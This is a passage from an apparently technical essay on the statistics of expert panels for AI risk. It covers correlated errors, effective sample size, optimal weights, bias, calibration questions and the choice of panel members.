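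Adding experts from the same three groups would not help the balanced panel much either. As the groups grow, the average correlation approaches (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 0.23, which caps the effective number at 4.3. Twelve experts from twelve different groups would be worth 5.7 independent experts.

For smaller panels, the theorem gives the average over all possible choices of members. Three people drawn at random from the balanced twelve are worth 2.1 independent experts on average, but three from different groups are worth 2.5, and three colleagues from the same group are worth 1.5.

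Types of expert may also differ in accuracy. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the best mix from each type's accuracy and from the covariance within and between types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in small panels, while the type whose members covary least should dominate in large ones. This is because the variance of the mean of n forecasts equals their average variance divided by n, plus (1 − 1/n) times their average covariance. As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches the average covariance, so individual accuracy matters a lot in a panel of three but very little in a panel of fifty.

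### The best weights

An organiser stuck with the lopsided panel can give the twelve answers different weights. Moving a little weight from one expert to another lowers the variance of the combined error if the second expert's error has a lower covariance with the combined error than the first's. The weights are therefore best when every expert's error has the same covariance with the combined error, because no such move can then help.

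With equal weights, the error of each of the ten colleagues has a covariance of 0.475σ² with the panel's error, compared with 0.175σ² for each of the two outsiders, so moving weight to the outsiders lowers the variance of the panel's error. The covariances become equal, at 0.325σ², when each colleague gets 5% of the weight and each outsider gets 25%. The variance of the panel's error is then also 0.325σ², so the panel is worth 1/0.325, or 3.08, independent experts, up from 2.35 with equal weights.

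The ten colleagues now have half the total weight, which is less than their share of the seats but more than the third they would get if the three groups counted equally. *Effective Sample Size* (Leinster, 2014) gives the similar example of estimating the average mass of men in Mali from three men, two of whom are brothers. Counting all three equally gives the brothers too much influence, but giving the third man as much weight as both brothers combined gives them too little.

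Giving each group equal weight, with a third for the ten colleagues together and a third for each outsider, yields an effective number of 2.86. This captures most of the gain, and the organiser needs to know only who belongs to which group.

In matrix notation, let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table with the experts' error variances on its diagonal and the covariances of every pair elsewhere. Let **1** be a column of ones and let w be the column of weights. Equal covariance with the combined error means that Σw is a constant times **1**. Multiplying by the inverse matrix, and making the weights add up to one, gives

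w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**).

The variance of the combined error is then 1/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). If the experts are equally accurate, Leinster explains that the effective number under the best weights is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of the correlation matrix. If their accuracy differs, the organiser has to choose a reference expert, because "worth three experts" means little without specifying how accurate those three are.

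### Why the best weights can be negative

The formula can give an expert a negative weight. Suppose the standard deviation of the errors is 10 points for expert A and 20 points for expert B, and their errors correlate at 0.9. The best weights are then 157% for A and −57% for B. If A answers 30% and B answers 40%, the combined estimate is about 24%, which is lower than both answers.

A negative weight on B makes sense because the two experts usually miss in the same direction, and B usually misses by more. If B's estimate is above A's, both are probably too high, and the gap between them indicates how far below A to go. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that, with two forecasts, a negative weight appears whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 0.5. When the correlation is exactly 0.5, the less accurate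 expert gets no weight. This can happen if B repeats A's answer with some noise added, because B then adds no information.

Equally accurate experts can get negative weights too, if their correlations differ. Suppose A and C have unrelated errors, while B draws on the sources of both and has errors that correlate at 0.7 with each of theirs. The best weights are 150% for A, −200% for B and 150% for C, which in theory make the panel worth ten independent experts. B's error is close to 0.7 times the sum of the other two errors, so subtracting B's answer cancels most of what A and C got wrong.

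*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) describes the more familiar case, in which m dependent experts are worth k independent ones and k is no larger than m. Leinster discusses an example by Morris Eaton in which k can exceed m even though no correlation is negative. As the correlation in that example increases, k first falls and then rises above m.

An organiser is unlikely to achieve this gain in practice. If B's correlation with each of the others is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the same weights produce an error variance 1.3 times that of a single expert. The panel is then worth 0.77 independent experts instead of ten, while a simple average would have been worth 1.67. A panel would need a very long record to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7 with confidence.

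Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested the formula on real data. They combined forecasts of US gross national product from four econometric models, calculating the weights from the 20 most recent sets of errors. In seven of eight comparisons, the simple average had a lower mean squared error than the forecast using these theoretically optimal weights. For nominal output four quarters ahead, the weighted forecast's squared error was 60% higher. Weights that accounted for each model's accuracy but ignored the correlations did about as well as the simple average.

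*Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* reports that weights meant to account for both accuracy and dependence generally perform poorly in practice, and gives their instability as an important reason. *Combining forecasts* (1990) explains that the weights are optimal only for someone who actually knows the variances and covariances.

A common remedy is to set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this steadies the estimated weights and improves the forecast, although zero is an arbitrary threshold. When they chose the threshold from the data instead, they beat equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment on a European Central Bank survey. Estimated weights can therefore do better than equal weights where the same forecasters answer the same questions year after year. AI risk panels rarely have such a record, so for them the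 best weights are more useful for seeing which members duplicate one another than for computing the final estimate.

### The result as a distance

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, were surprised by how little an extra correlated expert usually adds. They offered a geometrical explanation based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data in that direction. A gap of 10 is large where the data vary by 2 and small where they vary by 30.

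Two experts' answers can be plotted as a point on a graph, with one expert on each axis. If the true value rose by an amount d, both answers would tend to rise by d, and the point would move along the diagonal. The panel is informative if a move of that size is large compared with the experts' usual errors. When the errors are independent and equally large, they form a round cloud. Positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal, where an overestimate by both experts looks the same as a higher true value.

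The same picture works in n dimensions. A rise of d in every answer moves the point a distance of d√n. With equal accuracy and equal correlations, the variance of the errors in that direction is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ], while in every direction at right angles to it the variance is only σ²(1 − ρ). The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared length of the move divided by the variance along it:

D² = (d²/σ²) × n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

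For a single expert, the squared distance would be d²/σ², so the effective number of experts is the factor by which the panel multiplies it. With twelve experts and ρ = 0.5, the variance along the diagonal is 6.5σ², and the factor is 12/6.5, or 1.85. The panel agrees closely in all the other directions, but those directions describe only the differences between experts.

Morrison and Schmittlein also show that the formula gives "bizarre results" as the covariance matrix approaches singularity, the point at which one expert's error can be computed exactly from the others'. The cloud is then extremely thin. If its long axis lies exactly on the diagonal, the effective number falls towards one, as expected. If the experts differ in accuracy, the axis is tilted, so a move along the diagonal leaves the cloud almost at once and the effective number rises. In the example of A, with errors of 10 points,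 and B, with errors of 20, raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the pair's worth from 1.8 copies of A to 13. At 0.999 it reaches 126. The pair is worth this much only if the organiser knows the exact ratio between their mistakes, as the calculation assumes.

### One kind of question and one measure of error

An effective number of experts applies only to the questions used to estimate its ρ. The same survey of professional economists gives a ceiling of about 1.2 for growth in the nearest quarter and 1.7 for inflation. Similarly, members of an AI risk panel might have little information in common when they estimate how many criminals would attempt an attack, but all rely on a single evaluation report when they estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds.

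The number also depends on what counts as error. Hogarth has a formula of almost the same form, and Broomell and Budescu call the two essentially equivalent. But Hogarth's formula measures how well a panel's average correlates with the truth, and it uses the correlation between the experts' judgments, not their errors. The two careful experts from the earlier example have small, uncorrelated errors, and their judgments correlate at 0.96. The pair is worth two experts if we use the error correlation, but only 1.02 if we use the judgment correlation, because each expert already tracks the truth so well that a second can hardly improve the tracking. Both figures are correct, but an organiser who wants to know how far the panel's average may lie from the truth needs the error correlation.

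On yes-or-no questions, a panel's worth can also depend on what the experts answer, and the effective number averages over the possible answers. In the example of the three experts from one school, who are either all reliable or all guessing, mistakes correlate at 0.41, so the formula makes the three worth 1.65 experts. Measured by how far three yes answers move the odds on a logarithmic scale, they are worth 1.72. But if two say yes and one says no, all three must be guessing, so their answers are worth nothing. With normally distributed errors and a known ρ, by contrast, the precision of the average is the same whatever the experts answer.

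### What constant bias does to the calculation

All these formulas assume that the experts' errors average out to zero over many questions. If the whole panel has a constant bias b, the expected squared error of its average is

b² + σ²/(effective number).

Adding experts can shrink only the second term. The table below gives the root-mean-square error of the average, which is the square root of that sum, when individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The biased panels answer 7.5 points too high, or half a standard deviation.

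| Experts | ρ = 0, no bias | ρ = 0, biased | ρ = 0.3, no bias | ρ = 0.3, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| 50 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 11.3 |
| Lower limit | 0 | 7.5 | 8.2 | 11.1 |

With bias and ρ = 0.3, expanding a panel from twelve experts to fifty reduces its error by less than half a point. Even if the experts' random errors are independent, the bias keeps the panel worth less than four unbiased experts, because (15/7.5)² = 4. Twelve such experts are worth three unbiased ones, and fifty are worth 3.7. With both bias and correlation, a panel of any size is worth less than 1/(ρ + b²/σ²) unbiased, independent experts, which is 1.8 at ρ = 0.3. Removing the bias from a panel of twelve would lower its error from 11.7 points to 9.0, more than recruiting any number of experts could.

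A bias of 7.5 points isn't extreme. In the laboratory trial of novices, the median forecast was almost 22 points too high, although one cannot tell from a single question how much of that error was constant.

Extra experts also make a biased panel's confidence interval more misleading. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a 95% interval that ignores the bias contains the true value 59% of the time with twelve experts and 6% with fifty.

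The way an analyst computes ρ determines whether it includes bias. An ordinary correlation excludes constant bias. Diebold and colleagues assume that errors have a mean of zero and multiply the raw errors together, so any bias in the data would raise their ρ. For a panel with an ordinary correlation of 0.3 and a bias of half a standard deviation, the raw calculation gives 0.44. Twelve experts are then worth 2.1 people with the same bias, or 1.6 without it. Using the ordinary correlation would give 2.8.

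Clemen and Winkler checked for bias in the forecasts of national product. None of the 32 average errors differed significantly from zero, and when the two subtracted the averages anyway, the combined forecasts became slightly worse. Any estimate of bias contains error, so subtracting it helps only when the bias is large enough, or the record long enough, for the correction to outweigh that error.

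## Estimating the correlation when few answers are known

A panel's value depends heavily on ρ, but the organiser cannot estimate ρ from the panel's answers to the question at hand. Calibration questions are the best source for an estimate, and resolved forecasts on related matters are a poorer one. Without either, the organiser can only set a plausible range for ρ and see how much the result changes across it.

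### Why the spread of answers hides shared error

Leave constant bias aside, so that each expert's error is the shared part c plus an individual part r. Since ρ is the share of the error variance σ² that comes from c, r has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Expert i answers θ + c + rᵢ. Since θ and c are the same for everyone, they move all the answers together and vanish when the organiser subtracts the panel's mean. Only the individual errors contribute to the spread, so the sample variance of the answers, s², has the expected value

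E(s²) = σ²(1 − ρ).

For a given σ, a larger shared error therefore makes the mean less precise, even though the answers look more precise. The usual standard error, s/√n, is too small by a factor of about √{[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(1 − ρ)}. For twelve experts, the factor is 2.5 at ρ = 0.3 and 3.6 at ρ = 0.5. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval meant to contain the truth 95% of the time does so 61% of the time at ρ = 0.3 and 45% at ρ = 0.5.

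Suppose twelve experts' answers have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The table shows what that spread implies for different values of ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Standard deviation of one expert's error | Standard deviation of the mean's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 26.8 | 24.2 |

Every row fits the twelve answers equally well. No statistical technique can choose between the rows, because the data contain only the sum θ + c. Recruiting more experts would give a more precise estimate of that sum but would not separate θ from c. Asking more questions doesn't help much either if nobody knows the correct answers, since the experts' answers would then vary together partly because the correct answers vary from question to question.

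### Measuring dependence with calibration questions

Once the truth is known, the organiser can subtract it from each answer and correlate the resulting errors. But raw errors are awkward to use. Save (2025) points out in *Decoupled Copula Models* that the largest true value in applied studies can be more than 100,000 times the smallest. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, pooled 10,189 expert forecasts and found that the average percentage error never stabilised, because ever larger errors kept appearing. With data like these, a single question with extreme errors can determine the whole correlation.

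Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, avoided the problem by using a measure proposed by Jouini and Clemen that ignores the size of an error. An expert scores 1 on a question if the expert's median is above the true value and −1 otherwise, and the analyst correlates the scores of each pair of experts. Kallen and Cooke had records from 28 panels run by Delft University of Technology. One panel, which studied dispersion for a joint project of the EU and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had eight experts and 23 calibration questions. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.23 to 0.76 and averaged about 0.55. On eight of the questions all eight experts were too low, and on two they were all too high. If the experts had been independent, and each had been too low as often as they actually were, all eight would have been too low on fewer than one of the 23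 questions on average.

The dispersion panel also had a bias that the correlation doesn't measure. Each expert was too low more often than too high, and one was too low on 19 of the 23 questions. An organiser with such a record should report that tendency separately. If an expert is always on the same side of the truth, their scores don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

In a panel of five investment managers who estimated office rents, the average correlation was 0.32. Both this figure and the 0.55 understate the correlation because they ignore the size of the errors, so they need to be converted before they are used in the formula for the effective number of experts. For normally distributed errors centred on zero, the above-or-below correlation equals (2/π) × arcsin ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors themselves. This converts 0.55 to ρ = 0.76 and 0.32 to ρ = 0.48.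 The eight dispersion experts would then be equivalent to about 1.3 independent experts instead of 1.6, and the five managers to about 1.7 instead of 2.2. The conversion is rough for the dispersion panel because its errors were not centred on zero.

Kallen and Cooke also tested whether each panel's experts could be independent. They counted how often each pattern of highs and lows occurred, compared the counts with what independence would produce, and used simulation to judge whether the difference could be chance. They rejected independence in about half the panels, which they thought a weaker sign of dependence than many people would have expected. But they noticed that panels with more calibration questions showed dependence more often. Nine of the ten tested panels with at least 20 calibration questions failed the test, compared with three of the sixteen with fewer. The test probably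 missed a good deal of dependence in the panels with fewer questions, so an organiser who finds no significant correlation after ten calibration questions has learned very little.

Cooke's 2025 analysis covers 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions, with 698 experts and 586 questions in total. The experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity, so Cooke could locate the truth within each expert's distribution. If the truth lies at an expert's 90th percentile, for instance, the expert thought a value that high was unlikely. The correlation of these positions between experts averaged 0.39. Positions keep most of the information about the size of an error, so 0.39 needs hardly any conversion to give the correlation between errors. At that value, the average panel of about 17 experts is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts. In Cooke's example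 of a panel on carbon dioxide emissions, the assumption of independence was untenable for eight of the ten experts.

The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the true value. They tended to misplace their medians together, but only some gave ranges wide enough to allow for it. Cooke also looked for a link between agreement and accuracy and found no dependable one. Members whose ranges succeeded and failed along with the others' tended to be more accurate in panels whose members gave mostly sound probabilities, but less accurate in poor panels. An organiser would therefore have to know whether a panel was good before using agreement to pick out good experts.

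An expert's errors can also be correlated across questions. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies then in the Delft database and found correlation between experts more often than correlation within one expert's answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, cite Wilson's evidence that very few experts' errors are strongly correlated between questions. This helps in estimating ρ, because each calibration question then supplies nearly independent evidence.

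Estimating ρ still takes many questions. Suppose twelve equally accurate experts answer ten calibration questions and the estimate of ρ is 0.3. With normally distributed errors, a 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, so the panel could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.5 to 5.0 independent experts. With forty questions, the interval narrows to between 0.20 and 0.44, which is equivalent to between 2.1 and 3.7 independent experts. Adding experts hardly helps, because each question provides only one value of the shared error c however many people answer it. According to Cooke, Delft-style panels use 14 calibration questions on average.

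The questions also have to draw on the same shared information as the panel's real question. For a panel on AI-assisted hacking, an organiser might ask experts to predict test results that a developer has not yet released, or the results of a trial still under way. General-knowledge questions would not measure the relevant correlation, because experts answer them from different information.

### Borrowing from forecasts that have resolved

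Few AI risk panels can get forty suitable questions, or even ten. Past forecasts about AI by similar people offer a substitute. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including four about AI's performance in mathematics and on language tests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of those four questions.

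| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on every question, and both were least surprised by QuALITY and most surprised by the Olympiad. Organisers often mix the two groups in the hope that their mistakes will offset each other, but on these questions a mixed panel's answer would have fallen between two that were too low.

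The two groups also erred in the same direction on climate technology, but there they were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI and further off on climate, as one would expect if they simply thought all technology would advance faster. So we can't infer the size or direction of a shared error on one subject from shared errors on another.

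These results can't give a reliable estimate of ρ. The Institute singled them out as surprises, and they summarize groups, whereas ρ describes individuals. The four AI outcomes also probably had much the same cause, rapid progress in language models, so they amount to little more than one observation of the shared error. Across all 38 questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, so their errors must have been far from identical. Even so, there was no evidence that the medians were more accurate than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

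The virology forecast in the Institute's 2025 study of biological risk came true years early, and we can partly trace how a similar miss affects an estimate of danger. The median expert thought a large epidemic would be five times as likely if AI could match the top team. By the panel's own estimate, people who thought this ability was years away were therefore working with a risk about a fifth as large as the one they would have given had they known. Nobody can check whether the higher figure is close to correct.

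This is the closest test of danger estimates that resolved forecasts provide, and it is indirect. How dangerous a model is also depends on how many people would misuse it, how far its help would get them and what defences they would meet. Experts can misjudge any of these in the opposite direction, as forecasters did when they overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory with a model's help. People forecasting in 2022 could also be surprised by events over the next three years, a problem that a panel assessing an existing model does not face. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risk, so the AI misses do not show which side is wrong about the danger. An organiser can conclude that experts and superforecasters may share errors wherever an answer depends on AI's abilities, and should not assume the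 correlation between them is zero.

### Setting a range for ρ

When there is no usable record, the source audit can at least limit the guesswork. Before seeing any answers, the organiser notes what each pair of experts shares and writes down a low and a high value for the correlation between their errors. Measured correlations can guide these choices. They averaged 0.39 in Cooke's panels and were between 0.58 and 0.84 among the professional economic forecasters. For the invented panel of five experts in the audit table, the values might be as follows.

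| Pairs | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same documents, method and funder; have talked) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C with A, and C with B (C wrote the review the others read) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C and D (both have the full report; have talked) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| D with A, and D with B (different versions of one report) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| E with each of the other four (no visible link) | 0 | 0.2 |

Averaged over the ten pairs, ρ lies between 0.19 and 0.47, and the panel is worth between 2.8 and 1.7 independent experts. To turn this into a margin of error, the organiser must remember that the spread s understates the individual errors. Correcting for that gives

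standard error of the mean = s × √{[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / [n(1 − ρ)]}.

If the five answers have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 7.9 points at the low end of the range and 12.5 at the high end. The usual calculation would give 5.4. None of these figures allows for constant bias.

It is sometimes easier to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the panel's mean is 20 points below the level at which a developer would have to add safeguards, and the organiser wants that gap to be at least two standard errors. With these five experts, that holds only if ρ is below 0.33. The audit is consistent with values on both sides of 0.33, so the organiser cannot tell whether the panel meets this standard and would do better to look for new evidence than to argue over whether ρ is 0.3 or 0.4. Save similarly suggests that cautious decision makers simulate several possible patterns of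 dependence and examine how much the results vary.

### Is detailed modelling worth the trouble?

We use a range for ρ because nobody knows its value well. Statisticians have built far more detailed models, with a separate correlation for every pair of experts, but there is a serious case that such models aren't worth building. For twelve experts, a full model requires 66 correlations and 12 variances. With only ten calibration questions, an estimated correlation of 0.3 between two experts has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Forecasters call the success of the simple average over supposedly better weights the "forecast combination puzzle". Soule (2019) reviews the research on this puzzle in *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations*. Most of that research attributes the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights, which cancel the expected gain from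 using them.

Kallen and Cooke got poor results even from a model with only one correlation. They used a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, to combine the experts' distributions while allowing for their average correlation. On a measure of statistical accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the copula scored 0.0001 for the dispersion panel, compared with 0.15 for an equally weighted combination and 0.9 for the best combination weighted by performance. For the rents panel, the copula scored 0.02 and equal weights 0.12. The copula's distributions were much narrower than the equally weighted ones, without justification. The copula had in effect multiplied the experts' distributions together, so if one expert gave a value zero probability, the combined distribution did too.

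Save's thesis at Delft is the broadest recent test, with 47 elicitation studies. Save fitted several copulas to all but one of a study's calibration questions, then checked how well each predicted the experts' errors on the question left out. The Frank copula, which describes the whole panel's dependence with a single parameter, did better than assuming independence on 44% of the questions and worse on 56%. The more flexible vine copula did better on 35% and worse on 49%. Only a heavily restrained model did better more often than worse, at about 39% against 24%. When Save used that model to combine the experts' answers, it performed about as well as assuming independence. Save concludes that correcting individual experts' biases helped more than modelling their dependence.

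Save suggests that dependence may not change the predictions much, or that it may matter but be too hard to capture with so few questions. Only the first explanation would be reassuring. The restrained model linked experts only through pairs whose rank correlation exceeded 0.7, which for normal errors means a ρ of about 0.89. It would therefore have treated as independent many experts with the moderate dependence that Cooke measured. This weakens the result as evidence that moderate dependence is harmless, although Save's less restricted models did worse, which shows that dependence is hard to estimate.

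Wilson came to a more favourable view after finding that models that included the correlation produced better forecasts in the Delft studies where experts' errors were correlated. The two results are compatible if modelling dependence helps where it is strong and adds noise elsewhere, but an organiser with ten calibration questions often cannot tell which situation applies. One compromise is to estimate fewer quantities. For example, Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, sort the experts into clusters and use the calibration questions to correct their judgments.

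Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick (2024), in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, go further and replace all the pairwise correlations with one common value. Each expert keeps an individual error variance, estimated from past performance. For twelve experts this reduces 78 unknown quantities to 13, or to 12 if the analyst assumes the correlation instead of estimating it. With σᵢ for the standard deviation of expert i's errors, and S for the sum of 1/σ over all the experts, the best weights under a common correlation are proportional to

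(1/σᵢ) × [1/σᵢ − ρS / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)].

If three experts have independent errors with standard deviations of 10, 15 and 20 points, the best weights are 59%, 26% and 15%. If the correlation ρ between each pair of experts' errors is 0.3, the best weights are 73%, 21% and 6%. The weaker experts lose weight because the best expert's answer already reflects much of what they know and much of what they get wrong. Above ρ = 0.43, the weakest expert's weight turns negative, so using a modest value of ρ also protects against the extreme weights that make the full method unstable.

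Soule's earlier dissertation tested the idea on 74 series of economic forecasts, covering seven indicators in 15 countries, and on 23 sets of estimates from experiments. Weights based on a common correlation beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin across a wide range of these data. In simulations, the version that beat the average most often fixed the correlation at 0.3 instead of estimating it. Soule argues that this is no more radical than assuming that experts are equally accurate, as an equal-weight average does, or independent, as variance-based weights do. Soule also proposed using unequal weights only where the experts' records differ by more than chance could easily explain. In simulations, this made the combined estimate less likely to do worse than the simple average, with little loss of accuracy. The 2024 paper derives the best form for the common correlation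 and offers Bayesian estimators for it. Soule and colleagues report that the heuristic outperformed alternative methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short histories.

This answers the objection that dependence can't be modelled with few data, provided there are some data. The heuristic does better because it combines a rough allowance for correlation with a record of who has been more accurate. Without such a record, the organiser has to treat the panel's members as equally accurate, and the formula then gives everyone the same weight whatever ρ is. The common correlation still determines how precise the average is, but 0.3 may be too low for this. In Soule's economic data, the median correlation between pairs of forecasters ranged from 0.32 to 0.98, so 0.3 worked as a cautious setting for choosing weights but was not a measurement of how dependent the forecasters were. Twelve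 experts count as 2.8 independent ones at ρ = 0.3, and as 1.6 at ρ = 0.6, which is well within the range of those medians.

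## Choosing members who add information

An organiser who cannot measure ρ well can still lower it by choosing members carefully. They should next invite the candidate who would most improve the combined estimate, who is often not the most accurate one.

### Hogarth's rule

In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth asked how many experts a decision maker should consult when their opinions are related, and which ones. Hogarth's answer depends on the experts' judgment correlation and on their validity, which is the correlation between an expert's answers and the truth over many questions. As Broomell and Budescu restate it, if n experts have an average validity v and an average judgment correlation r, the validity of their mean answer is

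v√n / √[1 + (n − 1)r].

Hogarth concluded that a newcomer who lowers the average correlation between members' judgments can improve a panel more than the candidate with the highest validity. Suppose four experts each have a validity of 0.6 and their judgments correlate at 0.7. Their mean has a validity of 0.68. Candidate A has a validity of 0.7 and correlates at 0.8 with each member. Candidate B has a validity of 0.5 and correlates at 0.4 with each member. If everyone's judgments vary equally, adding A raises the validity of the mean to 0.70, while adding B raises it to 0.71. Adding an unlimited number of experts like the first four would raise it only to 0.72, so B alone provides most of that gain.

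Broomell and Budescu report that Ashton (1986) confirmed the main predictions of Hogarth's formula even when some of its assumptions did not hold. A more serious limitation for risk panels is that validity, like any correlation, does not measure constant bias. The formula is therefore better suited to a panel that ranks models from least to most dangerous than to one that must judge whether a probability exceeds a threshold.

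If candidates have a record of resolved forecasts, the organiser can measure their value to the group directly. Budescu and Chen score each judge by how much the crowd's accuracy changes when they leave that judge out, so somebody who only repeats what a good crowd already believes gets little credit. With 1,233 judges and almost 200 current events, weighting judges by these scores gave better forecasts than weighting them equally or by their individual accuracy. Budescu and Chen attribute the method's success to finding people who consistently outperform the crowd, which suggests that differing from the crowd was not enough.

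### The composition of a wise crowd

Davis-Stober and colleagues define a crowd's wisdom as the gap between the expected error of an individual and that of the crowd. The simple average's advantage over a randomly chosen member comes from an identity that holds for any set of answers to one question:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their answers.

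Because the variance cannot be negative, the average can do worse than a single drawn member only if the draw favours the better members, usually heavily. Suppose three experts make independent, unbiased errors with standard deviations of 5, 20 and 20 points. An organiser who relied on one of them would have to pick the best expert more than 82% of the time to beat their simple average. Davis-Stober and colleagues also prove that some rule for combining the answers, fixed in advance, always makes the crowd wise. In this example, giving the best expert 89% of the weight would beat even an organiser who always picked that expert.

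The same identity helps explain why Davis-Stober and colleagues recommend adding the judge who differs most from the rest. Their later paper, *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015), allows for biased members and finds that, in large groups, the diversity of the forecasts trades off linearly with the forecasters' accuracy. In the identity, an extra unit of average squared error leaves the panel's squared error unchanged if the variance also rises by one unit. Someone who answers wildly raises both terms by nearly the same amount, so adding them to a large panel barely changes its error.

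### A thirteenth member

Twelve equally accurate experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 12/6.5, or 1.846, independent experts. Adding a thirteenth of the same kind raises this to 13/7, or 1.857, a gain of about 0.01.

Suppose the thirteenth member is an outsider whose errors have twice the variance of the others' but no correlation with them. Under the best weights, the precisions of independent sources add up. The outsider has half the precision of one ordinary member, so the panel is equivalent to 1.846 + 0.5, or 2.346, independent ordinary members. The outsider gets 21% of the weight and each of the other twelve gets just under 7%.

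Few organisers would give the least accurate member three times as much weight as anyone else, and fewer would know that the right weight was 21%. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* calls a simple average reasonable when the decision maker knows little about the judges, which is usually the case with AI risk. With equal weights, the variance of the panel's error is (78 + 2)/169 times σ², where 78σ² is the variance of the twelve colleagues' summed errors. The panel is then worth 2.113, a gain of 0.27. This is about half of what the outsider could add with a 21% weight, but about 24 times what another colleague would add.

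### How bad an outsider can be

Write P for the expected squared error of the panel's average, M for the expected squared error of the candidate, and C for the expected product of the two errors. With equal weights, adding the candidate to n members lowers the expected squared error if

M + 2nC < (2n + 1)P.

For the twelve colleagues, the right-hand side is 25 × 0.542σ², or 13.5σ². If C is zero, an outsider does harm only when the outsider's squared error is more than 13.5 times that of an ordinary member. If ordinary members typically miss by 15 percentage points, the outsider would have to miss by more than about 55. The threshold is this high because the members largely duplicate one another. If the twelve were independent, it would be about 2.1 times an ordinary member's squared error.

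A panel's tolerance for a less accurate outsider falls quickly as the outsider's errors become more correlated with the members' errors. An outsider with twice the usual error variance makes the average worse if their errors correlate with each member's at more than 0.34. This could easily happen if an economist with no evidence on hacking reads the same evaluation report as the others and adjusts the report's figure by guesswork. People from another field help only if they bring their own evidence or a different way of interpreting the evidence.

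A new member's bias matters mainly when the panel already shares it. In the table, random error has a standard deviation of 15 points for each ordinary member and 21 points for each outsider, so an outsider's variance is about twice as large. The outsiders' random errors are uncorrelated with the panel's, and all members have equal weight.

| Thirteenth member | Root-mean-square error if the twelve are unbiased | If the twelve are 7.5 points too high |
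|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Another colleague | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Outsider, unbiased | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Outsider, 7.5 points too low | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| Outsider, 7.5 points too high | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| Outsider, 30 points too high | 10.6 | 13.8 |

If the twelve are unbiased, the outsider's bias would have to exceed 51 points to do harm. If the twelve are 7.5 points too high, an outsider's bias of 20 points in the same direction is enough to do harm, while a bias in the opposite direction helps by cancelling part of theirs. An organiser rarely knows which way a panel leans, but if everyone invited so far chose to work on AI risk, adding somebody who did not is a sensible hedge.

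Results from the real panels that Cooke analysed are less tidy than this arithmetic. Having more experts improved statistical accuracy, which measures how well the stated probabilities match the outcomes, but worsened the average percentage error. Dependence between the experts' medians worsened statistical accuracy and improved the average percentage error. A few very large misses dominate percentage errors, and each extra member may add one, so an organiser who recruits outsiders can expect an occasional absurd answer.

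### Filling the seats

Most panels recruit by job title, since job titles are easy to find. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects monthly forecasts about AI from several hundred experts, provides the best evidence on how much this helps. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences between these groups were rarely statistically significant. Individuals still disagreed widely, so most of their disagreement came from something other than profession. Disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation in the forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

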